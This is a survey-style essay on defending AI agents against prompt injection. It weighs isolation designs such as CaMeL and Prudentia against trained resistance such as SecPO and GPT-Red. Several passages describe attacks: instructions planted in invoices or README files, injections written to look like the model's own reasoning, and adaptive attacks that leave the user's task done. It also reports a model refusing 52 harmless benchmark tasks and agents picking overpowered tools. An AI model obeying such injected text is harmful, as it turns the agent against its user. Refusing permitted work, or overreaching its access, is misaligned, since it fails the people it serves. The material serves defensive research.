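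Agents already divide large jobs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents created an average of 6.69 sub-agents per easy task and 15.84 per hard task. Most of the increase came from one benchmark with very long tasks, which accounted for 14.6% of the hard tasks but 62.9% of the sub-agents created on them.

Who divides the job, and when, matters for security. A planner that divides it before reading anything still has to predict what the parts will be, while an agent that divides it after reading the invoices may add a part because of an attacker's text. The user can safely divide the job as the work goes on, because each new message from the user is trusted and can start a new plan. For example, once the user knows about the second charge, "Ask Alder for a credit for the second charge" is easy to plan.

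In the Claude Code sessions, users still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and a typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. Users seem to begin with the broadest request and then narrow it. An isolated agent could handle many of the later requests, but the first is the hardest to plan, and the planner has the least information at that point.

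### Boundaries that move

The fourth step assumes a boundary fixed at the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends instead that an agent's permissions cover only its current task and change as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is now practical because an agent's task arrives as text, which software can read to work out the necessary permissions as it assigns the work. The agent never receives credentials for anything else, so it can't misuse them, however capable it is.

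This works well for a request to summarise the open issues in one software repository, which requires two read-only tools. It works less well for the supplier bills, since the user's request mentions neither the warehouse system nor Alder's website. The software could grant more permissions when the agent discovers the double charge, but that discovery comes from an untrusted invoice. If the software grants them without anyone's approval, an attacker could use an invoice to gain permissions too. If a person must approve each increase, the task may succeed, but the user is interrupted each time. Many users already avoid such interruptions, starting 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

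Agents also use more access than their work requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 models across 544 scenarios, in which six models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The access an agent uses is therefore a poor measure of how much usefulness it would lose under isolation.

### How much of the shift comes from capability

The Codex figures give the share of users who sent at least one large request. That share could rise sharply even if large requests remained a small part of the total. The number of weekly users also grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so the later figures describe a different group of people. In Claude Code, ambitious users were asking for much more while the typical request barely changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under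 25 minutes to over 45, but the median stayed near 45 seconds.

Those longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that growing trust and product improvements probably contributed, and that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Anthropic also found that, even with the same model, Claude Sonnet (one of its mid-sized models), users delegated more in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. The cost of isolation could therefore grow between model releases because people get used to delegating.

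Some people may not want to delegate much more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work situations. In their written answers, people preferred to let AI do large parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. The situations were imagined, but actual use was not moving uniformly towards delegation either. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report found that collaborative use had risen slightly since the previous report.

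### Losses and forgone gains

A rising total doesn't mean that an isolated agent has become less useful than it was. Suppose the two invented models have these success rates:

| Model | Plannable, no isolation | Plannable, isolated | Open-ended, no isolation | Open-ended, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 60% | 65% | 5% |
| Stronger | 98% | 90% | 85% | 35% |

The gaps are the same as before, so the total usefulness cost still rises from 24 to 33.2 points. But the isolated agent's overall success rate rises too, from 54.5% to 57%, on much harder work. On the old mix of tasks, it would complete 84.5%. The increase in usefulness cost consists of gains users miss by isolating the stronger model, while they keep everything the weaker one could do for them.

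Those forgone gains matter to a company choosing today whether to isolate the stronger model, because the same model without restrictions would complete another 33 of every hundred jobs. The company can ignore them if it only wants to know whether isolation has made it worse off than last year. Anthropic describes this pressure in its account of containment, where it writes that not deploying agents means giving up more as they take on work that once required a person or a team.

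## The case that stronger models make isolation unnecessary

Users could keep those gains if the model could resist attacks without isolation. Suppose the agent that handles the supplier bills can always tell its user's instructions from the text it is reading. When an invoice contains an instruction to pay a new account, the agent treats it as information to check rather than a command to follow. It needs no fixed plan or quarantined model, so it can read everything, notice the double charge and take whatever steps are needed to investigate it. Isolating this agent would reduce the number of tasks it could complete and stop almost no attacks.

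The argument holds even if some attacks still succeed, as long as they do less harm than isolation would by stopping the agent from completing some tasks.

### Who argues this, and how far they go

The essay *Betting Against the Models*, about start-ups that sell security for AI agents, comes closest to claiming that stronger models make isolation unnecessary. It predicts that the leading model developers will stop their models from obeying instructions in text the models know to be untrusted, and argues that "a heavily restricted agent is a useless agent". But it also predicts that attacks through apparently trusted sources will continue, such as a request for a payment memo that cites "verbal CFO approval".

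Some people at Anthropic make nearly as strong a claim. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default in Claude Code. This mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that reviews each action. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The announcement is more cautious, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes the wider release of the company's browser agent to better defences, but calls prompt injection "a moving target".

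In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human employee, but still recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI also offers a Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is "not meant for everyone" and suits people at elevated risk.

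The common position, then, is that a model that resists attacks, usually with learned checks around it, is safe enough for everyday work, and that people with more to lose should accept tighter limits. Almost nobody argues that all agents can do without isolation.

### Ranking instructions by source

One way to train resistance is to teach the model whose instructions take priority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out OpenAI's ranking: system messages come first, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally the output of tools. The model starts with every possible response, *B*₀. Each source in turn allows a set of responses, *C*ᵢ, and the model keeps only those that satisfy it, unless none would remain:

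*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set is not empty; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

If the user says to pay only saved accounts and the invoice contains an instruction to pay a new one, the model can't follow both, so it follows the user. If the user said nothing about accounts, the instructions don't conflict, and a literal reading of the rule allows the model to pay whatever account the invoice lists. The ranking therefore protects best when someone has stated what the model must not do.

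Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with each rule, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short program checked whether the response had kept the rule. A model could otherwise score well by refusing everything that mentions a password, so the training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

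Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human attackers who adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Science and mathematics scores held up, but the model's win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

### Training on injected examples

Meta SecAlign, released in 2025, is trained with pairs of answers instead of a checking program. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *SecPO* and then try to improve it. Their lead author also led the work on Meta SecAlign. Suppose a user asks for a program to find the prime numbers in a range, and the accompanying data gives the range as 4 to 20. The trainer adds an unrelated instruction to the data, such as to write an anagram of "fire". The good answer is the original model's response to the request without the added instruction, and the bad answer is its response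 to the added instruction. Training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

The surrounding software puts untrusted text in its own type of message, and the model learns to use that text as information without following instructions in it. Like the isolation designs, this approach depends on software outside the model to identify which text is untrusted.

Meta SecAlign does very well against fixed attacks but not against adaptive ones. On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks on one instruction-following test from 98.9% to 2.9%, but adaptive attacks on the same test still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (*Heads of Security*, 2026) independently found a similar gap when they trained an attacking model against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. Their model succeeded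 82% of the time, compared with 5% for a fixed set of attacks.

### SecPO and training against optimised attacks

Chen and colleagues trace this weakness to two causes. Meta SecAlign trains only on crude injections, and its training objective keeps the new model close to the old one even on injected text, where the old model is insecure. For an answer *y*, define

*r*(*y*) = log *P*new(*y* | injected text) − log *P*old(*y* | injected text).

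Meta SecAlign then minimises

−log σ(β × [*r*(good) − *r*(bad)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. SecPO, published in October 2026, makes one change. It replaces the second term of *r*(*y*) with log *P*old(*y* | clean text).

An ideal model would respond to text containing an injection as if the injection weren't there, and to clean text exactly as the old model does. Nobody has such a model, but developers can get its responses during training by running the old model on the clean version of each text.

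Suppose the old model writes the anagram half the time when the injection is present and one time in a billion when it isn't. Once training has cut the rate with the injection to one in 10,000, Meta SecAlign's training signal weakens because the rate is already far below its baseline of one half. SecPO's signal stays strong because its baseline is one in a billion. SecPO therefore puts more weight on the examples in which an injection changed the old model's behavior most.

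The other change is adversarial training, which means training on attacks optimised against the model itself. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and a judge scores how far each one succeeded. The attacker uses the scores to write the next eight. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection goes into the training data. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished injections to train the larger Qwen model, with these results:

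| Qwen3.6-27B | Original model | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following: evolutionary search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Instruction following: tree search, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Instruction following: trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo: fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: evolutionary search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
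| AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

The first five rows give attack success rates, so lower is better, and the last two measure usefulness. None of the three adaptive attacks appeared in training. Under the evolutionary search, adversarial training alone cut the attack success rate on instruction following from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new objective cut it to 13.3%.

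SecPO's usefulness scores matter as much to this argument as its security. The model lost no measurable usefulness, and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which data should change the agent's next action, it completed 43 of 60 tasks, as many as the original model. In one task, it checked the rating of shoes the user had bought, found it too low and bought a better-rated pair. A plan-then-execute agent could do that only if its planner had prepared for a low rating.

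The adaptive AgentDojo test had only 80 cases, so its seven successful attacks are consistent with a true success rate of about 4% to 17%. Chen and colleagues also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning in their main experiments, although many agents rely on it.

The attacks that still worked were mostly disguised as part of the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and a README file contained the claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a small program with weak cryptography. The agent did both. In a separate set of 1,838 attacks on agents, 140 succeeded, and in 75 of those the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not suspect anything.

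OpenAI does adversarial training on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model with a varied group of defending models, using about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, while the defenders had to resist it and finish the original task, so they couldn't earn a reward by refusing to work. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

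In one attack, GPT-Red wrote a search result in the style of the defender's private reasoning, including an invented policy. The defender mistook this for its own reasoning and sent out simulated user data. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that points to the same weakness. Models seem to rely more on the style of a text than on the markers that show where it came from.

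### The usefulness cost of resistance

A model that resists attacks can still be less useful than the original. Shilov and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign matched the original model when a question stood alone, but did much worse when the prompt included worked examples. On one set of school mathematics problems, adding one worked example cut its score from 92% to 2%, while the original model stayed at about 93%. They suspect narrow training data was the cause. Their own defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds 46,080 adjustable numbers that control how much attention the model gives to untrusted text. This kept scores close to the original's and cut the success rate of their strongest trained attacker to 1%. An attacker with access to a smaller defended model's weights could still break it, but needed about three times as much computation.

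Chen and colleagues find a similar loss of usefulness in commercial models. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic trained heavily against injections, completed 70.0% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to refusals of harmless tasks. If so, a user who drops isolation for such a model would still lose some usefulness. SecPO's results suggest that this loss is avoidable.

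### Whether capability itself helps

A more capable model should better understand what its user wants, and so notice that forwarding the mailbox has nothing to do with summarising notes. OpenAI reports that models became less vulnerable to crude injections as they became smarter, and that attackers responded with social engineering. But Guo and colleagues warn that training a model to follow instructions can also make it more likely to follow malicious ones. A capable model is also better at carrying out an attack once an attacker has fooled it.

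The best early evidence on model size comes from Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They found that without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust to attacks. The 2024 version, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, describes experiments in which models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters classified text, for example as spam or not. The attacks added ten tokens to the end of the text to make the model give the wrong answer. Retraining a model from a different random start could change its robustness as much as making it ten times larger.

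Adversarial training showed a much clearer pattern, with larger models learning more from each attack they saw. Howe and colleagues also trained models on random endings and tested them on optimised ones. The attack success rate fell below 25% after four rounds for models above 100 million parameters, but stayed near 70% or higher for smaller models even after ten. However, each round takes more computation with a larger model, and in the 2025 results, extra computation helped attackers more than defenders at every size. Howe and colleagues think larger models might eventually reverse this. Their models were tiny by current standards and had no tools, so the results are better evidence about training than about today's agents.

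Chen and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Without a defence, adaptive attacks on the instruction-following test succeeded at least 98% of the time against both the 8-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model, although attacks that strong could hide a modest difference between the models. With SecPO, the two models had similar attack success rates under both search attacks. In the researchers' comparison, the defended 27-billion-parameter model was about as secure as GPT-5.5, which they believe is at least 100 times larger. Security seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. If so, better models will make isolation less necessary only as long as developers keep training them to resist attacks.

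### When isolation is worth its cost

Suppose attackers target a share *q* of tasks, a share *a* of those attacks succeed without isolation, and each success costs *L*. If isolation stops the attacks and loses usefulness worth *c* per task, it pays when

*q* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

In an invented example, one task in 1,000 is attacked. If 3% of attacks succeed and each successful attack costs $10,000, the expected loss is $0.30 per task. A later model cuts the success rate to 0.3%, so its owner gives it access to more valuable accounts, and a successful attack now costs $200,000. The expected loss doubles to $0.60 per task, and so does the need for isolation, even though attacks succeed one-tenth as often.

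The answer also depends on *c*, which is roughly the utility gap times the value of a completed task. With a gap of 10 points and tasks worth $5 each, isolation costs $0.50 per task, so it would be worth using with the later model but not the earlier one. If the later model's tasks were worth $10 each, isolation would cost $1 per task and wouldn't be worth using with either model.

At a cost of $0.50, the success rate above which isolation pays depends heavily on the stakes:

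| Loss from a successful attack | Isolation pays if attacks succeed more than |
|---|---|
| $100 | Never |
| $10,000 | 5% of the time |
| $200,000 | 0.25% of the time |

This supports the common position that resistance is enough for low-stakes work. At $100, isolation wouldn't pay even if every attack succeeded.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because its terms affect one another. An agent with access to more money will attract more attacks, which raises *q*. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If one attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time and attempts are independent, 800 attempts succeed about 91% of the time. An injection that works on one agent may also work on every other agent that uses the same model, so the losses could happen all at once. Isolation doesn't stop every attack, so *a* should count only the attacks it would prevent.

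### Tendencies and guarantees

The objection in principle is that training can make a model tend to behave a certain way but can't guarantee that it will. Willison writes that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade" because an attacker will look for the other 1%. VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* quotes OpenAI comparing prompt injection to scams, which are also unlikely ever to disappear.

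Tests can show that a model usually resists attacks, but they can't guarantee that it always will. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and trick it into revealing a secret. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for similar ones is probably below 0.05%, but a new kind of attack could do much better. The success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign rose from 2.9% to over 90% when the attackers changed their methods.

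Defenders of trained resistance can reply that people and ordinary software offer no guarantees either. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual. Still, isolated agents often need a person's approval when a policy blocks a task, so the result matters for isolation.

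Isolation software can fail too. Chen and colleagues point to recent failures of sandboxes that people had believed secure. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that even defences built around the model will need learned models for some security decisions that depend on context.

But employers don't rely on people's judgement alone. In OpenAI's analogy, a customer service worker who can give refunds will sometimes be fooled, so the company's software caps the refunds. The comparison with software is also limited, because fixing a hole in a sandbox stops that attack, while retraining a model only makes the attack less likely to work. Nobody can list the other attacks that still work on the retrained model. Willison accepts that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

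## Whether the measured cost falls as models improve

People who follow that advice still lose some usefulness to isolation, and several experiments have measured the loss with models of different strength. In the two most recent experiments, the strongest commercial models lost less usefulness than most older ones, but among small open models, the better ones lost more than the weaker ones.

### From Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5

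In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in systems of cooperating agents, where an orchestrator receives the user's request and hands parts of it to specialists. They compared agents without isolation, agents that each ran CaMeL separately ("individual CaMeL"), and their extension, multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message from the orchestrator into instructions, which the specialist's planner reads, and named values, which the planner can pass to tools but can't see. The interpreter doesn't allow the instructions to depend on any tool's output. To send Dora feedback on her website, for example, the orchestrator writes "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content" and puts her name and the feedback in the named values. The planner therefore has to plan without seeing who the recipient is or what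 the message says.

One of the two benchmarks, AssetOpsBench, consists of professional tasks about industrial equipment. A language model that knows the expected actions and results does the grading. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 of its 141 tasks because the data they asked for did not exist, so the judge could only grade how an agent reported the failure. The results on the other 112 were:

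| AssetOpsBench | No isolation | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Gap, individual | Retention, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 43.8 points | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 20.5 points | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 16.9 points | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 5.4 points | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 21.4 points | 76% |

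Individual CaMeL lowered usefulness by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. These two models did almost equally well without isolation, but Fable 5 lost four times as many points as GPT-5.5 and slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the runs are treated as independent, the 16-point difference between their losses has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is probably real. GPT-5.5's loss of 5.4 points is small enough to be chance.

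The second benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, uses AgentDojo's 97 tasks but divides the tools in each setting among two to four specialists. This didn't make the tasks harder, since the five models averaged 71.0% on the original and 71.7% on the new version without isolation.

| MultiAgentDojo | No isolation | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Gap, individual | Retention, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
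| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 14.4 points | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 34.0 points | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 40.3 points | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 13.4 points | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 15.5 points | 78% |

Here the gap in points is widest for the two models in the middle. Flash Lite lost about as many points as GPT-5.5, but only because it started with so few. The share of successes each model kept under individual CaMeL shows the change more clearly. It was about half for the three weaker models and more than three quarters for the two strongest.

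Fable 5 scored low without isolation because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, although none contained an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associates features of AgentDojo with attacks and becomes cautious. They therefore also report its results on the other 45 tasks, of which it completed 91.1% without isolation and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL, a gap of 6.7 points, or three tasks.

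The smaller set may understate the usefulness cost of isolation. The published percentages imply that Fable 5 completed 26 of the 52 excluded tasks without isolation, so it must have refused some of them in only some of the runs. With individual CaMeL it completed 14, so 12 of the 15 tasks that Fable 5 lost to isolation were among those it sometimes refused. If isolation makes refusals more likely, perhaps because each agent sees only a fragment of a request, the refusals are part of that cost. They would matter much less in ordinary use if the model was reacting to a famous benchmark.

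Protecting the messages between agents lowered usefulness on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for the two strongest models. The losses were larger on MultiAgentDojo, at 8.7 and 4.1 points. GPT-4.1 lost a further 16.1 points on AssetOpsBench and 13.4 on MultiAgentDojo, so the added difficulty of planning from an outline mainly affected weaker planners. Isolation reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% with individual CaMeL and to zero with multi-CaMeL.

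Most of the failures under both designs came from committing to a plan too early. An agent would learn from a tool's result that it needed another action, but the program had no path that included it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this pattern by reading the logs but did not count how many of the missing actions a better planner could have foreseen. That count would show how much further the gap can shrink.

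### Fifteen small open models

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) found a much larger loss of usefulness. They tested 15 open-weight models. Thirteen had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest had 35 billion. On the original AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL cut the models' average success rate by 34.5 percentage points, from 59.4% to 24.9%.

Many tasks failed before the agent did anything, because the planner's program would not run. This happened in more than 15% of episodes with eight of the models, even though CaMeL gives the planner up to ten rounds to fix its errors. With Granite-4.2-8B it happened in 68%, because the model returned no code. The repair rounds also used many tokens. CaMeL averaged 94,000 tokens per episode, compared with 28,000 for an agent without isolation. On one Slack task, Qwen3-1.7B used 30 model calls without running any tools.

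Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's capability and how often its programs failed to run. This is weak evidence against a trend, because with 15 models a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. The result also covers only broken programs, which are one cause of lost tasks.

The loss of tasks does follow a trend, and it runs the opposite way from the one Peters-Gill and colleagues found. Seven of the 15 models completed at least 65% of the tasks without isolation. Their average was 81%, and CaMeL reduced it to 30%. The other eight fell from 40% to 21%. The better models thus lost about 52 points and the weaker ones about 19, and the better models also kept a smaller fraction of their successes. Individual models varied widely:

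| Model | No isolation | CaMeL | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 10.3% | 7.2 points | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 19.6% | 13.4 points | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 23.7% | 23.7 points | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 36.1 points | 45% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% | 18.6% | 19.5 points | 49% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% | 33.0% | 16.5 points | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% | 53.6% | 27.8 points | 66% |
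| Granite-4.2-8B | 75.3% | 9.3% | 66.0 points | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 32.0% | 61.8 points | 34% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the cost rose with model size on both measures. In Google's Gemma-4 family, the share of episodes without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest, and success with CaMeL nearly tripled. Retention rose, but the gap still widened by eight points because the agent without isolation gained more points.

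These models seem to have become good at calling tools one at a time but not at planning before they see the data. Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest case. Without isolation it scored 93.8%, higher than the 88.7% that GPT-5.5 achieved on AgentDojo in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, but with CaMeL it completed only about a third of the tasks. A high score on this benchmark is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can write a plan for data it hasn't seen.

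Writing code is only part of the difficulty. In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, the planner lists up to ten tool calls instead of writing a program. It bases the list only on the user's request, and ordinary software then decides which calls to allow. For instance, the software permits a payment only if the request states the recipient and the amount. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed just 28.1% of tasks on average, and 27.8% with Qwen3.5-9B.

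Xu and colleagues traced 1,046 of CapLite's failures. In 43% of them, the plan lacked an action the task needed or contained a wrong one, and most of those plans contained no action that would change anything. The software stopped to ask the user about a value that wasn't in the request in only 8 to 12% of the failures. The small models therefore failed much more often because of poor planning, which a better model could improve, than because of rules that no model could satisfy.

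Other designs preserved more usefulness but let more attacks through, and a smaller loss of usefulness is an improvement only if protection stays the same. In Progent, the agent's own model writes a policy that says which tool calls to allow. Progent kept average task success at 43.8%, but 676 attacks succeeded, compared with 20 for CaMeL. Its attack success rate rose from 3.0% with Qwen3-1.7B to 14.2% with Qwen3-32B, because the larger models were easier to hijack and their policies were no better at blocking the harmful tool calls that followed.

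### Do the two studies conflict?

The results for commercial and open models agree more than their averages suggest. With individual CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, the commercial models Flash Lite, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 48% and 55% of their successes. The 15 open models kept between 12% and 67%, a range that includes all three. Only GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 kept a larger share than every open model.

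One explanation is that improvements help the agent without isolation more until models reach some threshold of capability, after which the isolated agent starts to catch up, as in the earlier calculation for long tasks. However, two models from two companies are weak evidence for a threshold, and differences between the experiments could have produced part of the contrast.

Xu and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and limited most responses to 2,048 tokens. This probably hurt CaMeL more than the unprotected agent, which can spread its thinking over many calls. Xu and colleagues also enforced CaMeL's data policies, while Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any. Some of the open models' losses must therefore come from blocked actions, which were absent from the commercial models' tests.

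### FIDES with a weaker and a stronger planner

The experiments on FIDES help separate the usefulness lost to planning blind from the usefulness lost to policies. The table shows the utility gap between FIDES and an ordinary agent without policies, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. The gap is calculated from Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o and o1.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
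| Ordinary agent, no policies | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Points lost by hiding data from the planner | 23.7 | 6.3 |
| Further points lost by enforcing policies | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Total utility gap | 34.3 | 23.2 |

The stronger model reduced the total loss of usefulness by about a third. The loss from hiding data fell by nearly three quarters, but the loss from enforcing policies rose by more than half. A planner that mishandles hidden data fails many tasks before any policy applies, while a better one gets far enough for a policy to stop it, so some tasks in effect moved from the first kind of failure to the second.

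The first of these losses understates how much secure planning reduces usefulness, because FIDES lets its planner open hidden data. With policies off, nothing stops the planner from acting on that data, and Costa and colleagues counted 21 successful attacks on the GPT-4o version. CaMeL without policies still prevents untrusted text from adding actions, so the agents in the two "policies off" results aren't equally safe.

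The total gap also shrank unevenly. It fell from 16 points to 5.5 in the office workspace, from 29 to 14 in travel, and from 46 to 33 in Slack, but only from 46 to 40 in banking, where many tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

Under the strictest version of the design, average success was 46.5% with GPT-4o but only 18.1% with o1, the stronger model. This version had no quarantined model, and the planner had instructions to halt if it needed to read hidden data. Many of GPT-4o's successes were guesses. In some travel tasks, for example, it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. The most likely explanation for the gap is that o1 more often halted as instructed. If so, part of the usefulness that a weak model appears to keep under isolation comes from lucky guesses, and a better model may lose it by following its instructions.

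### Planners that know the security policy

In 2025, Costa and colleagues suggested making planners aware of the security policies. Kolluri and colleagues built such a planner into Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES.

Prudentia adds each tool's policy to its description and shows the planner how trustworthy its context is. Before opening hidden data, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the tools it will call afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which then counts as trusted. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user once before opening it, while an agent that simply opened the email would need approval for each of the ten actions.

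Kolluri and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on AgentDojo, five times each. The FIDES and Prudentia columns include only tasks the agent finished without human help.

| Model | Ordinary agent | FIDES | Prudentia | Gap, FIDES | Gap, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 21.9 points | 29.7 points |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 12.4 points | 3.4 points |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 16.9 points | 10.7 points |
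| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 15.2 points | −0.4 points |

Knowing the policies made GPT-4o worse by about 8 points but helped the other three models, all of which reason before they answer, by 6 to 16 points. Without isolation, o3-mini completed fewer tasks than GPT-4o, but with Prudentia it completed many more. The ability to reason through constraints seems to matter more for an isolated agent than general success with tools. It is therefore harder to draw conclusions from the small open models' results, which Xu and colleagues obtained with reasoning switched off.

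The design mattered as much as the model. Under FIDES, the gap was no smaller with GPT-5 than with o3-mini. Three reasoning models of different strength all lost 12 to 17 points without a planner that took the policies into account. With GPT-4o, though, the extra planning in Prudentia made each task cost roughly twice as much as under FIDES.

Isolation may still reduce the number of tasks GPT-5 completes. The ordinary agent used AgentDojo's short standard instructions, while Prudentia's planner had long instructions, worked examples and a planning tool. When Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person approved every blocked action, Prudentia completed 80.0% of tasks with GPT-5, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary agent. The additional guidance therefore probably improved Prudentia's performance for reasons unrelated to security. Measured against 80.0%, the policies still lowered task completion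 by about seven percentage points.

Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to isolation. Many agents without isolation ask for permission before any action with consequences, so an evaluation that lets them act freely compares isolation with something people may not use. If the ordinary GPT-5 agent must also work without human help, and so may take none of those actions, it completes only 35.1% of tasks, and isolation more than doubles its usefulness. This is the right comparison for a company whose staff approve each of those actions, but many users turn permission prompts off, and for them a closer baseline is the 72.3% of tasks the ordinary agent completes when it acts freely.

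Isolation can also help an agent finish its work during an attack. On WASP, a set of browser tasks with planted injections, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with all four models tested, because the injected text often confused the ordinary agent. These tasks were easy for an isolated agent because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the planner to read anything untrusted.

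Research on policy-aware planning has since moved to systems with several agents, which *Kaer* (2026) studies. These systems can benefit more from such planning because an orchestrator with access to the rules could avoid assigning a specialist a job that its policies will block.

### Whether the planner or the reader improved

The studies by Peters-Gill, Xu, Costa and their colleagues each used one model as both the planner and the quarantined model. When a better model raised the success rate, it may have written better plans, read the hidden text more accurately, or both. The argument that better *planners* shrink the usefulness cost depends on which of these happened. So does the choice of which role to spend money on, unless the user upgrades both at once.

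In *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a planner divided each of 84 AgentDojo tasks into steps and an executor carried them out. The study varied the model in each role separately. The planner could inspect the accounts and revise its plan, so the study did not test isolation, but it does show which role is more sensitive to a weak model.

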